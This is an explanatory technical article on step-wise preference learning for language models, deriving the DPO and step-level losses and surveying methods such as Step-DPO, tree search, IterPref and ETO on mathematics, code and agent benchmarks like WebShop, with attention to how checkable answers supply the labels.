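# Step-wise preference learning for LLM agents, and its dependence on tasks with checkable answers

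## What is step-wise preference learning, and what problem does it address?

Step-wise preference learning trains language models on comparisons between alternative next steps. A trainer takes a task that the model has partly finished, marks one of two possible next steps as better, and adjusts the model to make the better one more likely. Older forms of preference learning compare whole answers. Researchers developed the best-known step-wise versions for mathematics, where one bad line can ruin a long solution. They have since applied the method to agents, which are language models that work on a task over several turns, calling tools or acting in an environment and reading the results.

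### An agent goes shopping

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated online shop stocked with about 1.18 million real products. An agent receives a written request, such as one for waterproof black and blue sneakers with soft soles for under 90 dollars, and has to find and buy a matching pair. It can type a search, open a product, read the description, choose a colour or size, go back, and buy.

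Each of these actions, together with any reasoning the model writes before it, is one *step*. After every step the shop returns a new page, the *observation*. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps and observations in one attempt, up to the purchase, and a step's *history* is everything that precedes it. The *policy* is the model, seen as a rule for choosing the next step from the history. A *rollout* is the continuation produced by running the policy from a point partway through an attempt to the end. Because the policy draws its steps from a probability distribution, two rollouts from the same point can end differently.

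Here is an invented attempt of ten steps, the most that some experiments in this shop allow:

1. Search for waterproof sneakers with soft soles.
2. Open one of the results.
3. Read its description, which shows that the shoe is not waterproof.
4. Go back to the search page.
5. Search again in different words.
6. Open a second shoe, which is waterproof and soft-soled, costs 75 dollars and comes in several colours.
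7. Choose plain black.
8. Read the description.
9. Return to the product page.
10. Buy.

A program computes a score only at the purchase. It counts how many of the requested attributes, options and price limits the purchase meets, divides by the number requested, and multiplies by a factor for the type of product. This purchase meets both attributes and the price limit but not the one requested option, so it meets three out of four, or 0.75. Yao and colleagues count only a score of 1 as success, so the attempt failed.

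The shopping task is a *verifiable task*, meaning that a program can check the outcome against ground truth with little compute. Ground truth is a label that doesn't depend on the model. Here, the product data and the terms of the request determine it. Choosing a present that a particular friend will like is not a verifiable task, although the agent's clicks would be much the same.

### From comparisons to a training loss

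Preference learning needs a link between "this answer is better than that one" and a number that training can optimise. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ the reward, a number for how good an answer is. Then the probability that $y_1$ wins the comparison is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

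where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts: adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

Trainers used to apply this model in two stages. They fitted a separate reward model to human comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's average reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The policy that solves the penalised problem best has a known form,

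$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and computing it is far too expensive. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and drops out of the difference that Bradley-Terry needs. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO. It is easiest to read with a symbol $g_\theta$ for how much more likely an answer has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale:

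$$g_\theta(y \mid x) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w \mid x) - g_\theta(y_l \mid x)\,]\big)\Big]$$

In these two formulas, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data set of pairs. The reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before this training, is the baseline for measuring changes in the policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to it. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the pairs that the policy currently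 ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect.

Nothing in the loss requires $y$ to be a complete answer. Put the history $h$ in with the prompt, let the next step $a$ take the place of the answer, and the result is the step-level loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,h,\,a_w,\,a_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(a_w \mid x, h) - g_\theta(a_l \mid x, h)\,]\big)\Big]$$

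The loss compares only the two candidates $a_w$ and $a_l$, which follow the same history. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) made this substitution for steps of mathematical reasoning. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made it for an agent's actions, though the trained model ranks candidate actions for a separate agent.

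The term is used more loosely than the formula suggests. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) uses step-level pairs that share a history but continue to the end of the task, so the comparison covers the next step and everything after it. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) follows the formula strictly. It compares two single actions in the same state, and its loss counts only the words of the action, excluding the text of the pages the agent has read.

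### Credit assignment

Why go to the trouble? Consider what the whole-answer loss does with the shopping attempt. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory and $a_t$ is the step the policy took after history $h_t$. Suppose the trainer pairs this failed attempt with a successful one that went straight to a different shoe. Lowering the probability of the failed trajectory means lowering all ten terms of the sum, each with the same weight. The agent went wrong at step seven, but the update penalizes the six sound steps before it just as much. It makes the agent less likely to read a description before buying (step three), to drop an unsuitable product (step four) and to try a better search (step five).

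A step-level pair avoids this. Its history is the first six steps, which are sound and serve only as context. Its preferred step is "choose black and blue", and its dispreferred step is "choose plain black".

If the successful attempt began with the same six steps, their terms would appear on both sides of the comparison in the whole-answer loss and cancel, so those steps would not be penalized. However, two separate attempts at a long task seldom begin identically. Sound steps also turn up in successful attempts, so the undeserved penalties partly average out over many pairs. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, calls giving every word of an attempt the same credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts.

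The general problem is *credit assignment*, which *Stop Summation* (2025), following the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, defines as how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions that went into it. The problem applies to failures as well, because, as *InT* (2026) points out, failed attempts contain correct steps and successful attempts contain wrong ones. It gets worse as attempts get longer. Zhang puts agent trajectories at ten to more than a hundred turns, and cites one software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A single "failed" at the end of such a record gives a model very little to learn from. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues argue in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that another mark of failure also adds little on hard problems, because most attempts at them contain an error somewhere.

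### Two things called ground truth

To build the step-level pair above, somebody had to know that step seven was the bad one. The shop's program returned only a score of 0.75, which does not identify the bad step.

An *outcome label* records whether the finished attempt succeeded, while a *step label* records whether one step was good. Writers use "ground truth" for both, which causes much confusion. A stored answer to a mathematics problem provides an outcome label, as does a suite of unit tests, the small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should. Neither provides step labels. For example, a failing test can show that the finished program is broken without showing which of the agent's forty edits was the mistake.

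Lightman and colleagues could grade final answers to their mathematics problems automatically, but they found no simple way to automate the grading of steps, so they hired people, who produced about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. These labels still depended on human judgement, and to qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of screening questions. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) identifies a formal verifier that checks each inference as the only real alternative to having an expert read every step, but few tasks come in a form that such a verifier can read.

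An outcome label can also misrepresent the steps that led to the outcome. Lightman and colleagues note that automatic grading passes solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. If a trainer treats every step of a passing solution as correct, the faulty steps become examples for the model to imitate.

A large enough collection of outcomes can sometimes show which option is better, but Zhang gives a small case in which it cannot. In this case, an agent's choice always matches some hidden fact about the environment, and every attempt succeeds. The log never contains the other choice under the same hidden conditions, so it is equally compatible with either option being better on average. To find out which is better, someone has to restore the same state and try both.

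The *Monte Carlo estimate* of a step's quality is the share of rollouts that succeed when several are run from just after that step. Suppose six of eight rollouts succeed from the point after step six, but only two of eight from the point after step seven. The drop from 0.75 to 0.25 locates the mistake at step seven without anyone reading the steps. The estimate converts outcome labels into approximate step labels, so it requires a way to check the outcome of each of the sixteen rollouts.

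It also measures something slightly different from correctness. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish labels for whether a step is correct in itself from labels for how likely it is to lead to a correct answer, and they observe that a logically correct step need not improve the chances of one. Conversely, a wrong step need not reduce those chances much. In the shopping attempt, plain black was the wrong choice, but the agent could have changed the colour at any time before buying, so a policy that usually notices such slips would still score well from there. In mathematics, by contrast, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a solution that contains an error as wrong from that point on, because later lines inherit the error and their own correctness is no longer well defined. Steps eight to ten of the shopping attempt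 have no obvious label, because rereading the description did no harm and the mistake became final only when the agent pressed "buy".

### Scoring steps without a check

Labelling every step by hand takes a lot of human work, and rollouts take a lot of computation, so trainers often use a model to score individual steps. This is called a *process reward model*, or PRM. An outcome reward model, by contrast, scores only the complete attempt. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on the human labels to predict, after each line, whether the line was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A ten-line solution with 95% confidence in every line therefore scores only about 60%.

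A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a ground-truth check, often without special training. It may use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that it applies one at a time. Judges are useful because they can assess outputs that have no stored answer, such as an essay or a piece of advice. Liu and colleagues warn that a rubric that leaves out an important requirement can produce a misleading score, even when the feedback reads fluently.

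A score from a PRM or a judge is a prediction. It may be a very good one, but it is tied to ground truth only through the labels that trained the scorer or a later test of its accuracy. This is easy to overlook because the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ is computed the same way whether a formal verifier, a human annotator or another language model chose the preferred and dispreferred steps.

When a program can check the result of a task, trainers can use outcomes to build step-level preference pairs and test afterwards whether the training helped. Much of the work that people would like to give agents, such as a literature review or a negotiation by email, has no such check. The question is how far step-wise preference learning depends on having one, and how much of its benefit remains when a judge's opinion has to replace it.

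## How are step-level pairs built when the answer can be checked?

Trainers can tell that a solution to a mathematics problem failed by comparing its answer with a stored one, and they have several ways to find the faulty step. Most of these methods generate more solutions and check them against the stored answer too.

### The Step-DPO pipeline

Lai and colleagues build their pairs in three stages. First, they give the model a problem and prompt it to number its steps. A program compares the final answer with the stored one, and they keep only the solutions whose answers don't match.

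Next, a person or GPT-4 (one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time) reads each failed solution from the start to find the first wrong step, which can't be identified from the stored answer alone. That step becomes the dispreferred step $a_l$, and the correct steps before it become the history $h$.

The same model then continues from $h$ several times. A program again compares each final answer with the stored one, and the first step of a continuation whose answer matches becomes the preferred step $a_w$. Because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer, a person or GPT-4 may also read the candidates for $a_w$ and remove the wrong ones.

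The stored answer determines which solutions failed and which retries succeeded. GPT-4 or a person judges where the error is in each failed solution, but doesn't have to write any mathematics.

One example asks for the smallest positive $x$ such that $x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$, meaning that the two sides leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The model takes three correct steps to reduce this to finding a positive number equivalent to −2505. In step four, it tries to add 12 until the result is positive, but writes −2505 + 12 · 210 = 30 when the sum is 15. This error leads it to answer 6 instead of 3. In the preferred step, the model instead divides −2505 by 12, which gives −208 with a remainder of −9, and adds 12 to the remainder to get 3.

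The plan in the dispreferred step was sound. Adding 12 209 times gives 3, and the extra 12 would not have changed the answer, since 15 and 3 leave the same remainder. The only real mistake is in one sum, but the loss lowers the probability of the whole step, including the sentence that states the plan. A step-level pair narrows credit assignment to a single step, but it does not identify which part of that step is wrong.

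Lai and colleagues collected about 10,000 pairs and tested their effect on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Training on the pairs raised the score of Qwen2-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, from 54.8% to 55.8%, and the score of the much larger Qwen2-72B-SFT from 61.7% to 64.7%. These scores date from June 2024, and small models have since passed 90% on a 500-problem subset of the test.

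Lai and colleagues compared Step-DPO with ordinary DPO, which compares whole answers, using 5,000 pairs for each method. Ordinary DPO added 0.2 points to the 7B model's score and 0.8 to the 72B model's, while Step-DPO added 1.0 and 2.4. A score near 55% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 7B result is weak evidence by itself, though the 72B result is firmer.

### Why the model's own steps work better

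Lai and colleagues got a better result with the 7B model when it generated the preferred steps itself, although having GPT-4 write the correct step as well would be simpler. The model scored 55.8% on MATH with its own steps, 55.1% with GPT-4's, and 54.8% with no step-level training.

Their explanation is that a step from another source is very improbable under the model being trained, and that the training signal fades before the probability has risen far enough. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how much probabilities change relative to their starting values. Suppose a GPT-4 step starts with a probability of $10^{-30}$ and training makes it a thousand times more likely. At $\beta = 0.4$, the value used for the 7B model, that increase alone reduces the pair's weight in further updates to about an eighth of its initial value, yet the model will still almost never write the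 step. A step sampled from the model itself starts at a much higher probability, so the same proportional increase can change what the model does.

A similar argument applies to the dispreferred step. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* that training on pairs from a fixed source can fail when that source almost never produces a bad answer the current model favours. The model can fit every pair perfectly and still keep giving that answer, because no pair penalised it. They therefore draw new pairs from the latest version of the policy in each round of training.

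The experimental support from Lai and colleagues is weak, a 0.7-point difference on one small model. But the two arguments don't depend on that result, and they apply to any attempt to reuse one model's pairs to train another.

### Causing an error on purpose

In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) induce errors instead of searching for them. They take a solution that reached the stored answer, cut it off at a random step, and have the model continue from there at a raised temperature, which makes it pick less likely words more often. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4, because a sudden jump to a high value tended to produce gibberish. They keep a continuation if its final answer is wrong.

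Everything before the cut comes from a correct solution, so the error must come after it, and nobody has to read the solution to know that. The method doesn't identify which later step contains the error, so the loss compares the two endings in full. Lu and colleagues mix these pairs with about 13,000 ordinary whole-solution pairs and report better results than DPO alone on three 7B models.

The method assumes that if a solution reaches the right answer, all its steps are correct. Lu and colleagues tested this by reading 87 such solutions, and found errors in 2 of the 369 steps. This supports the assumption for their data, which consisted of open-ended problems and excluded solutions containing words like "error" or "apologies". The assumption would be less safe for multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess correctly.

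Mistakes made at a high temperature may also differ from the ones the model makes in normal use. If they do, Xie and colleagues' argument applies, and training could leave the usual mistakes uncorrected.

### The Monte Carlo estimate and its sampling error

The Monte Carlo estimate offers another way to locate an error. For a step $a$ after history $h$, it is the share of $N$ rollouts that reach the stored answer:

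$$\hat{q}(h,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,\text{answer}_j = \text{stored answer}\,]$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If $q$ is the true success rate from that point, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$. For $q = 0.6$ and five rollouts, this is 0.22, which is larger than the difference in success rate between many pairs of candidate steps.

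Suppose that one step has a true success rate of 0.6 and its rival 0.4, and a trainer prefers whichever scores higher. The chances of going wrong depend on the number of rollouts:

| Rollouts per step | Worse step scores higher | Tie | Share of pairs with the wrong label, after dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 20% | 21% |
| 8 | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| 32 | 4% | 3% | 4% |

With five rollouts, about one pair in five labels the worse step as the better one. Training can still work with some wrong labels because the correct ones outnumber them, but comparisons between steps of similar quality add a lot of noise.

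More rollouts help, but they take more computation. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives the total as $M \times K \times N$ rollouts for $M$ solutions of $K$ steps each, with $N$ rollouts per step. For 32 solutions of ten steps and eight rollouts per step, a single problem needs 2,560 rollouts. Nearly all the computation goes into generating them, because comparing their final answers with the stored one takes almost no time. The method would be impractical if an expert had to judge each answer.

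### Tree search

Separate rollouts waste their intermediate steps, because nobody scores them. Tree search uses these steps by arranging the attempts as a tree, in which each node is a partial solution and each branch is a possible next step. Liu and colleagues describe tree search as a common way of scoring steps for preference learning.

Xie and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. Each round starts at the top of the tree and follows branches that have scored well or had few visits. At the edge of the tree, the model proposes new steps and continues to a final answer. A program checks the answer, and the result updates the value of every step on the path. After many rounds, a step's value reflects all the attempts that passed through it, and most of the search has gone into promising steps. At each depth, the highest-valued and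 lowest-valued steps with the same parent form a pair, so a tree ten steps deep yields ten pairs.

Xie and colleagues base step values on the sum of two scores. The first is 1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an unfinished solution. The second is the model's own estimate of the probability that its reasoning so far is correct.

They also allow for uncertain labels. If the search visited the preferred step $N_w$ times and the dispreferred one $N_l$ times, the loss treats the label as having a probability of

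$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N_w/N_l + 1}$$

of being the wrong way round. Nine visits against three give $\alpha = 0.25$. Since the search returns more often to steps that look good, a lopsided count is some evidence that the label is right.

This procedure raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B by 5.9 points to 81.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 5.8 points to 34.7% on MATH. The largest gain was 15.8 points, on the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-C. These gains can't be attributed to the step-level pairs alone, because Xie and colleagues also kept collecting fresh data from the policy as it improved. For MATH, they had to add steps from the reference solutions because the initial model did so poorly. If a search never reaches a right answer, every path gets the same outcome score, so outcomes alone can't be used to rank the steps.

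Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, drop the self-evaluation, so that only the check on the final answer moves a step's value. For each of 15,000 questions they build trees until they have four correct solutions or have built ten trees. They also keep the numerical values that a pair throws away. A small extra layer on the policy learns to predict a step's value, and the loss has three parts:

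- the usual DPO loss on the pair
- a penalty if the predicted value of the preferred step doesn't exceed that of the dispreferred step by a set margin
- a term that keeps the gap in predicted values close to the gap implied by the policy's own probabilities

When the trained model solves a new problem, the extra layer can help it choose between candidate steps. Even without that help, the model scored 2.1 points higher on MATH than DeepSeekMath-Instruct, which has the same base model, and 16.2 points higher on a set of undergraduate science problems, but 2.0 points lower on GSM8K. DeepSeekMath-Instruct was trained on 776,000 supervised examples, while this model was trained on 56,000 correct solutions from the trees. Their training differs in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of step-level pairs.

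Two steps with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 get the same preference label as two with 0.55 and 0.45, although the choice matters far more in the first case. *CPL* (2024) therefore feeds estimates of each step's *advantage* into the DPO loss, meaning the amount by which the step's expected result exceeds the policy's average from the same point. CPL also criticizes first-error methods like Step-DPO for exploring too few of the possible lines of reasoning, but grants that their labels may be more accurate.

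*GPO* (2025) proves that DPO on step-level pairs, with preferences determined by advantage, has the same optimal policy as an objective that multiplies each step's log-probability by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the step's advantage. On this account, building pairs from tree search is an indirect form of reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each step.

### Learning from every step

Step-DPO takes one faulty step from each failed solution and ignores the others. Xu and colleagues object that this is really a way of constructing data, since the loss is still ordinary DPO. Their own method compares whole solutions but gives each step its own weight in the update, based on a score from a process reward model. In a dispreferred solution, step $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the weight

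$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}},$$

so that low-scoring steps take most of the penalty. In a preferred solution the signs are reversed, and high-scoring steps get most of the encouragement. The constant $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weights differ. Take a failed solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. At $\gamma = 1$ the third step gets 49% of the penalty, and at $\gamma = 5$ it gets 93%. At $\gamma = 0$ all three get equal shares, as in ordinary DPO.

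To save compute when training the reward model, Xu and colleagues skip the rollouts and label every step in a solution with that solution's final outcome. Many of these labels are wrong, because the good opening steps of a failed solution all get a zero. However, with 32 solutions per problem, similar steps also appear in successful solutions and get a one. A model trained on both labels will tend to predict a value near the success rate, which is the quantity the Monte Carlo rollouts were used to estimate. Xu and colleagues report better results than DPO and Step-DPO on four base models, without using labels from GPT-4.

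*Step-KTO* (2025) extends KTO, a loss that uses single outputs marked good or bad instead of pairs, by also marking the individual steps. Training raises the implied reward of good steps relative to a baseline and lowers that of bad ones. A separate term does the same for the whole solution, based on whether its final answer is correct. This suits data in which a bad step has no good alternative from the same history.

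Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) replace the pair with a ranked list in *TPO*. They start from the 10,795 pairs that Lai and colleagues released, collect ten solutions per problem, and train the model to reproduce the ranking. Two failed solutions can then rank differently if one got further before going wrong. The loss also weights each pair of corresponding steps by how similar they are in meaning, to compensate for the small differences between solutions that share much of their reasoning.

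A right-or-wrong check can't supply such a ranking, so ChatGPT scores each solution from −100 to 100, using a correct solution for reference. Liao and colleagues report that TPO beats DPO across five models, but the finer labels depend on ChatGPT's judgment. Having a correct solution makes the scoring much easier than it would be for an unsolved problem.

### Code

For code, unit tests replace the stored answer. Preference methods for code have mostly compared whole programs by the share of tests they pass, even though a failing program may be right in all but a line or two. *IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should compute the sample variance of a list of ages but divides by the number of ages instead of by one less. The rest of the code is correct.

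Wu and colleagues find the faulty lines by debugging. GPT-4o writes a task, a program and a set of tests. If the program fails, GPT-4o revises it using the error message, for up to five rounds. About 37% of the programs passed on the first attempt and 67.5% by the end. The researchers keep the programs that failed at first and passed later. They treat the passing version as preferred and a random earlier version as dispreferred, then compare the two line by line to find what changed.

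Training raises the probability of the entire passing program but lowers only the changed lines of the failed one. In the DPO loss, the term for the dispreferred program becomes

$$g_\theta^{D}(y_l \mid x) = \sum_{i \in D} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})},$$

where $D$ is the set of tokens in the changed lines, $y_{l,i}$ is token $i$ of the failed program and $y_{l,<i}$ is everything before it. The two programs needn't begin with the same lines, so these aren't step-level pairs in the strict sense. They do solve the same problem, since correct lines in a failed program escape the penalty.

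Wu and colleagues had 59,302 pairs after GPT-4o removed those that differed only in details such as formatting or variable names. On CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, ordinary DPO lowered the average of nine benchmark scores from 49.3% to 47.0%, while their version raised it to 52.5%. On a DeepSeek model of the same size, ordinary DPO left the average at 45.5% and their version brought it to 48.8%.

The check is weakened by GPT-4o having written both the programs and the tests. If it misunderstood a task the same way both times, a wrong program would pass. The final scores come from benchmarks with their own tests, so the gains don't depend on GPT-4o's tests always being right.

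*nvBench 2.0* (2025) follows the original Step-DPO method more closely. The task is to turn a request in ordinary language into a chart, and the data set contains the correct intermediate steps as well as the finished result. The trainers compare the model's steps with the stored ones until they reach the first error, then use the stored step at that position as the preferred one. Because they have ground truth for each step, they don't need GPT-4 or rollouts. The preferred steps come from outside the model, which Lai and colleagues found less effective, although the model has had some fine-tuning before it generates the faulty steps.

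### Reasoning models in 2026

By 2026 Step-DPO had become a standard baseline and a component of longer training procedures, often with steps labelled differently. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, includes a Step-DPO stage that takes its labels from a process reward model based on eight sampled completions per step, instead of from GPT-4.

The original 10,000 pairs from 2024 are still in use. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports results for seven models trained on them with Step-DPO. Scores on MATH rose by 0.1 to 1.4 points, and changes on GSM8K ranged from −0.1 to +1.2 points. For Qwen3-8B, one of the newer models, the average over four test sets didn't change. Several of the seven models were released after the pairs, so they can't have generated the preferred steps themselves. This may partly explain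 the small gains, as may the newer models' higher starting scores.

The same work adds a second training stage, in which the model learns to recover from a mistake. The wrong step goes into the history. The preferred continuation is a statement of the error followed by the correct step, and the dispreferred continuation is the next step of the original failed solution. In the remainder problem, the history would end with the false sum of 30, the preferred continuation would include a correction and the working for the 3, and the dispreferred one would continue from 30. The 8,416 new pairs come from rearranging the old ones, so they require no further checks. With this stage, the average gain over the untrained model was between 0.5 and 5.2 points, compared with −0.1 to 4.8 for Step-DPO alone.

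Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, generate new pairs in every round and apply them to reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. One part of their model plans the next step by writing a short description, and another carries it out. Both learn from step-level pairs. For each candidate step, the researchers run eight rollouts, using a small, fast model for the easier test sets, and combine the results with a learned estimate of the chance of success.

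They keep a pair only if the logarithms of the two estimated success rates differ by more than 0.4, so the preferred step's estimated rate must be about 1.5 times the other's. In raw counts out of eight, six successes against four would qualify, but seven against five would not. The rule gives less protection on very hard problems. One success against none would pass, even though two equally poor steps, each with a true success rate of 5%, would produce at least one success for one step and none for the other about 45% of the time.

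Xiong and colleagues compared several methods on the same amount of training data. One was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses only the final outcome of each attempt. The scores below are averages, in per cent, over four test sets in mathematics, science and logic, all with answers that a program can check:

| Base model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | Planner and executor with Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
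| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42 | 48 | 48 | 54 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 53 | 60 | 60 | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 59 | 60 | 66 |

Step-DPO beats whole-answer DPO by six to eight points, a much wider margin than Lai and colleagues found on the shorter solutions of 2024. A wider margin would be expected if penalizing a whole attempt for one bad step does more damage as attempts get longer. But Step-DPO does no better than GRPO, which uses no step labels. The best scores also required the planner. When Xiong and colleagues trained the full two-part Llama model with ordinary DPO, it averaged 55%.

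## How does the method carry over to agents that act in an environment?

A model writes a mathematical solution alone, as a single text, whereas an agent's attempt alternates between the model's steps and what the environment returns. The agent's actions can also change things outside the text. These differences affect how trainers collect preference pairs and compute the loss.

### What changes when a step is an action

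Returning to an earlier step is easy in mathematics, because the trainer can give the model the same opening lines and let it continue. With an agent, the environment also has to return to its earlier state. The trainer can restart a simulated shop and replay the same clicks, because each click has a fixed effect. But a live website may have changed, and the trainer can't unsend an email the agent sent while exploring. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) names email, payments and filings as areas where mistakes during a search could be hard to reverse.

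Attempts also differ in length. One attempt to buy a shoe may take five steps and another ten, so the seventh step of the longer one has no counterpart in the shorter one. To get step-level pairs, trainers therefore branch from a shared history instead of lining up two separate attempts.

The loss has to change because a trajectory contains text that the model read but didn't write, such as web pages and error messages. Let $o_t$ be the observation after step $t$, and $P$ the probability that the environment returns it. The probability of the whole record is then

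$$p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_t)\, P(o_t \mid x, h_t, a_t).$$

DPO only uses the ratio between this probability and the same one under the reference model. Training doesn't change the environment, so the $P$ factors are identical in both and cancel:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} = \sum_t g_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_t)$$

The loss should therefore count only the agent's own words and skip, or "mask", the observations. Otherwise, training also adjusts how well the model predicts the observations.

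*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of masking. Its agents solve mathematics problems by writing Python code and reading the output, for up to six rounds. The researchers sampled 30 attempts per problem, checked the final answers against the stored ones, and paired a successful attempt with a failed one. They discarded attempts in which the model ignored a bug in its code and still gave the right answer, because it had probably memorised that answer.

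They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over GSM8K and MATH, masked DPO scored 1.2 to 2.4 points higher than unmasked DPO. Gemma-1.1-7B, for example, rose from 61.8% to 67.6% with masking and to 65.3% without it. In one of their examples, a badly written program produced a long, garbled error message. Masking might help because learning to predict such text is no use for solving problems.

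These pairs compare whole attempts. Strict step-level pairs don't need masking, because they compare single actions.

Masking is a complete solution only if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always produce the same observations. Otherwise, the exact expression for an attempt's reward contains an additional term,

$$\sum_t \big[V(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\,V(h_{t+1})\big],$$

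where $V(h)$ is the value of being at history $h$, and the expectation is over the observations that could have followed the agent's action. The term measures luck. If a restaurant happens to have a free table at the requested time, the attempt goes better than the agent's choices alone would explain, and the masked loss credits its choices with the difference. For a code interpreter, the term is zero. Xiong, Shi and colleagues note that it isn't zero when the observations come from a person or another language model, and they leave the correction to future work.

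### What supplies the outcome labels

Most research on agents uses a small set of environments, and few of them involve mathematics or code:

| Environment | Task | Source of the outcome label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buy a product that fits a request | A program compares the purchase with the request | 0 to 1 |
| ALFWorld | Do household chores in a text simulation, such as putting a pencil on a desk | The simulator reports whether the agent completed the chore | 0 or 1 |
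| ScienceWorld | Carry out school science experiments in a text simulation | The simulator awards points for subgoals | 0 to 1 |
| InterCodeSQL | Answer a question by querying a database | A program compares the records returned with the correct ones | 0 to 1 |
| HotPotQA | Answer a question by searching Wikipedia | A program compares the answer with a stored one | 0 or 1 |
| OpenTable | Book a restaurant table on the live website | GPT-4-V, a model that can read images, judges the result | 0 or 1 |

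InterCodeSQL is the only one of these that requires writing code. Its score is the number of records that appear in both the agent's result and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct result has ten records and the agent finds eight of them plus two wrong ones, it scores 8/12, or 0.67.

Unlike OpenTable, the first five have a stored target for each task, such as the correct records or the goal of the chore, so a program can score them. ScienceWorld's subgoals also help show where an attempt went wrong.

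### ETO: pairing whole attempts

The most direct way to apply DPO to agents is to treat an entire attempt as the answer. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) does this with exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). ETO first fine-tunes a model on expert trajectories from people, GPT-4 or a search program. The agent then attempts every training task once. If its score differs from the expert's, the two trajectories form a pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. After training on these pairs, the agent can attempt the tasks again to produce new failures.

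After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored an average of 63.1 out of 100 on WebShop, and ETO raised this to 67.4. On new variations of the ScienceWorld tasks, such as boiling lead after practising with water, ETO raised the average from 53.0 to 65.0.

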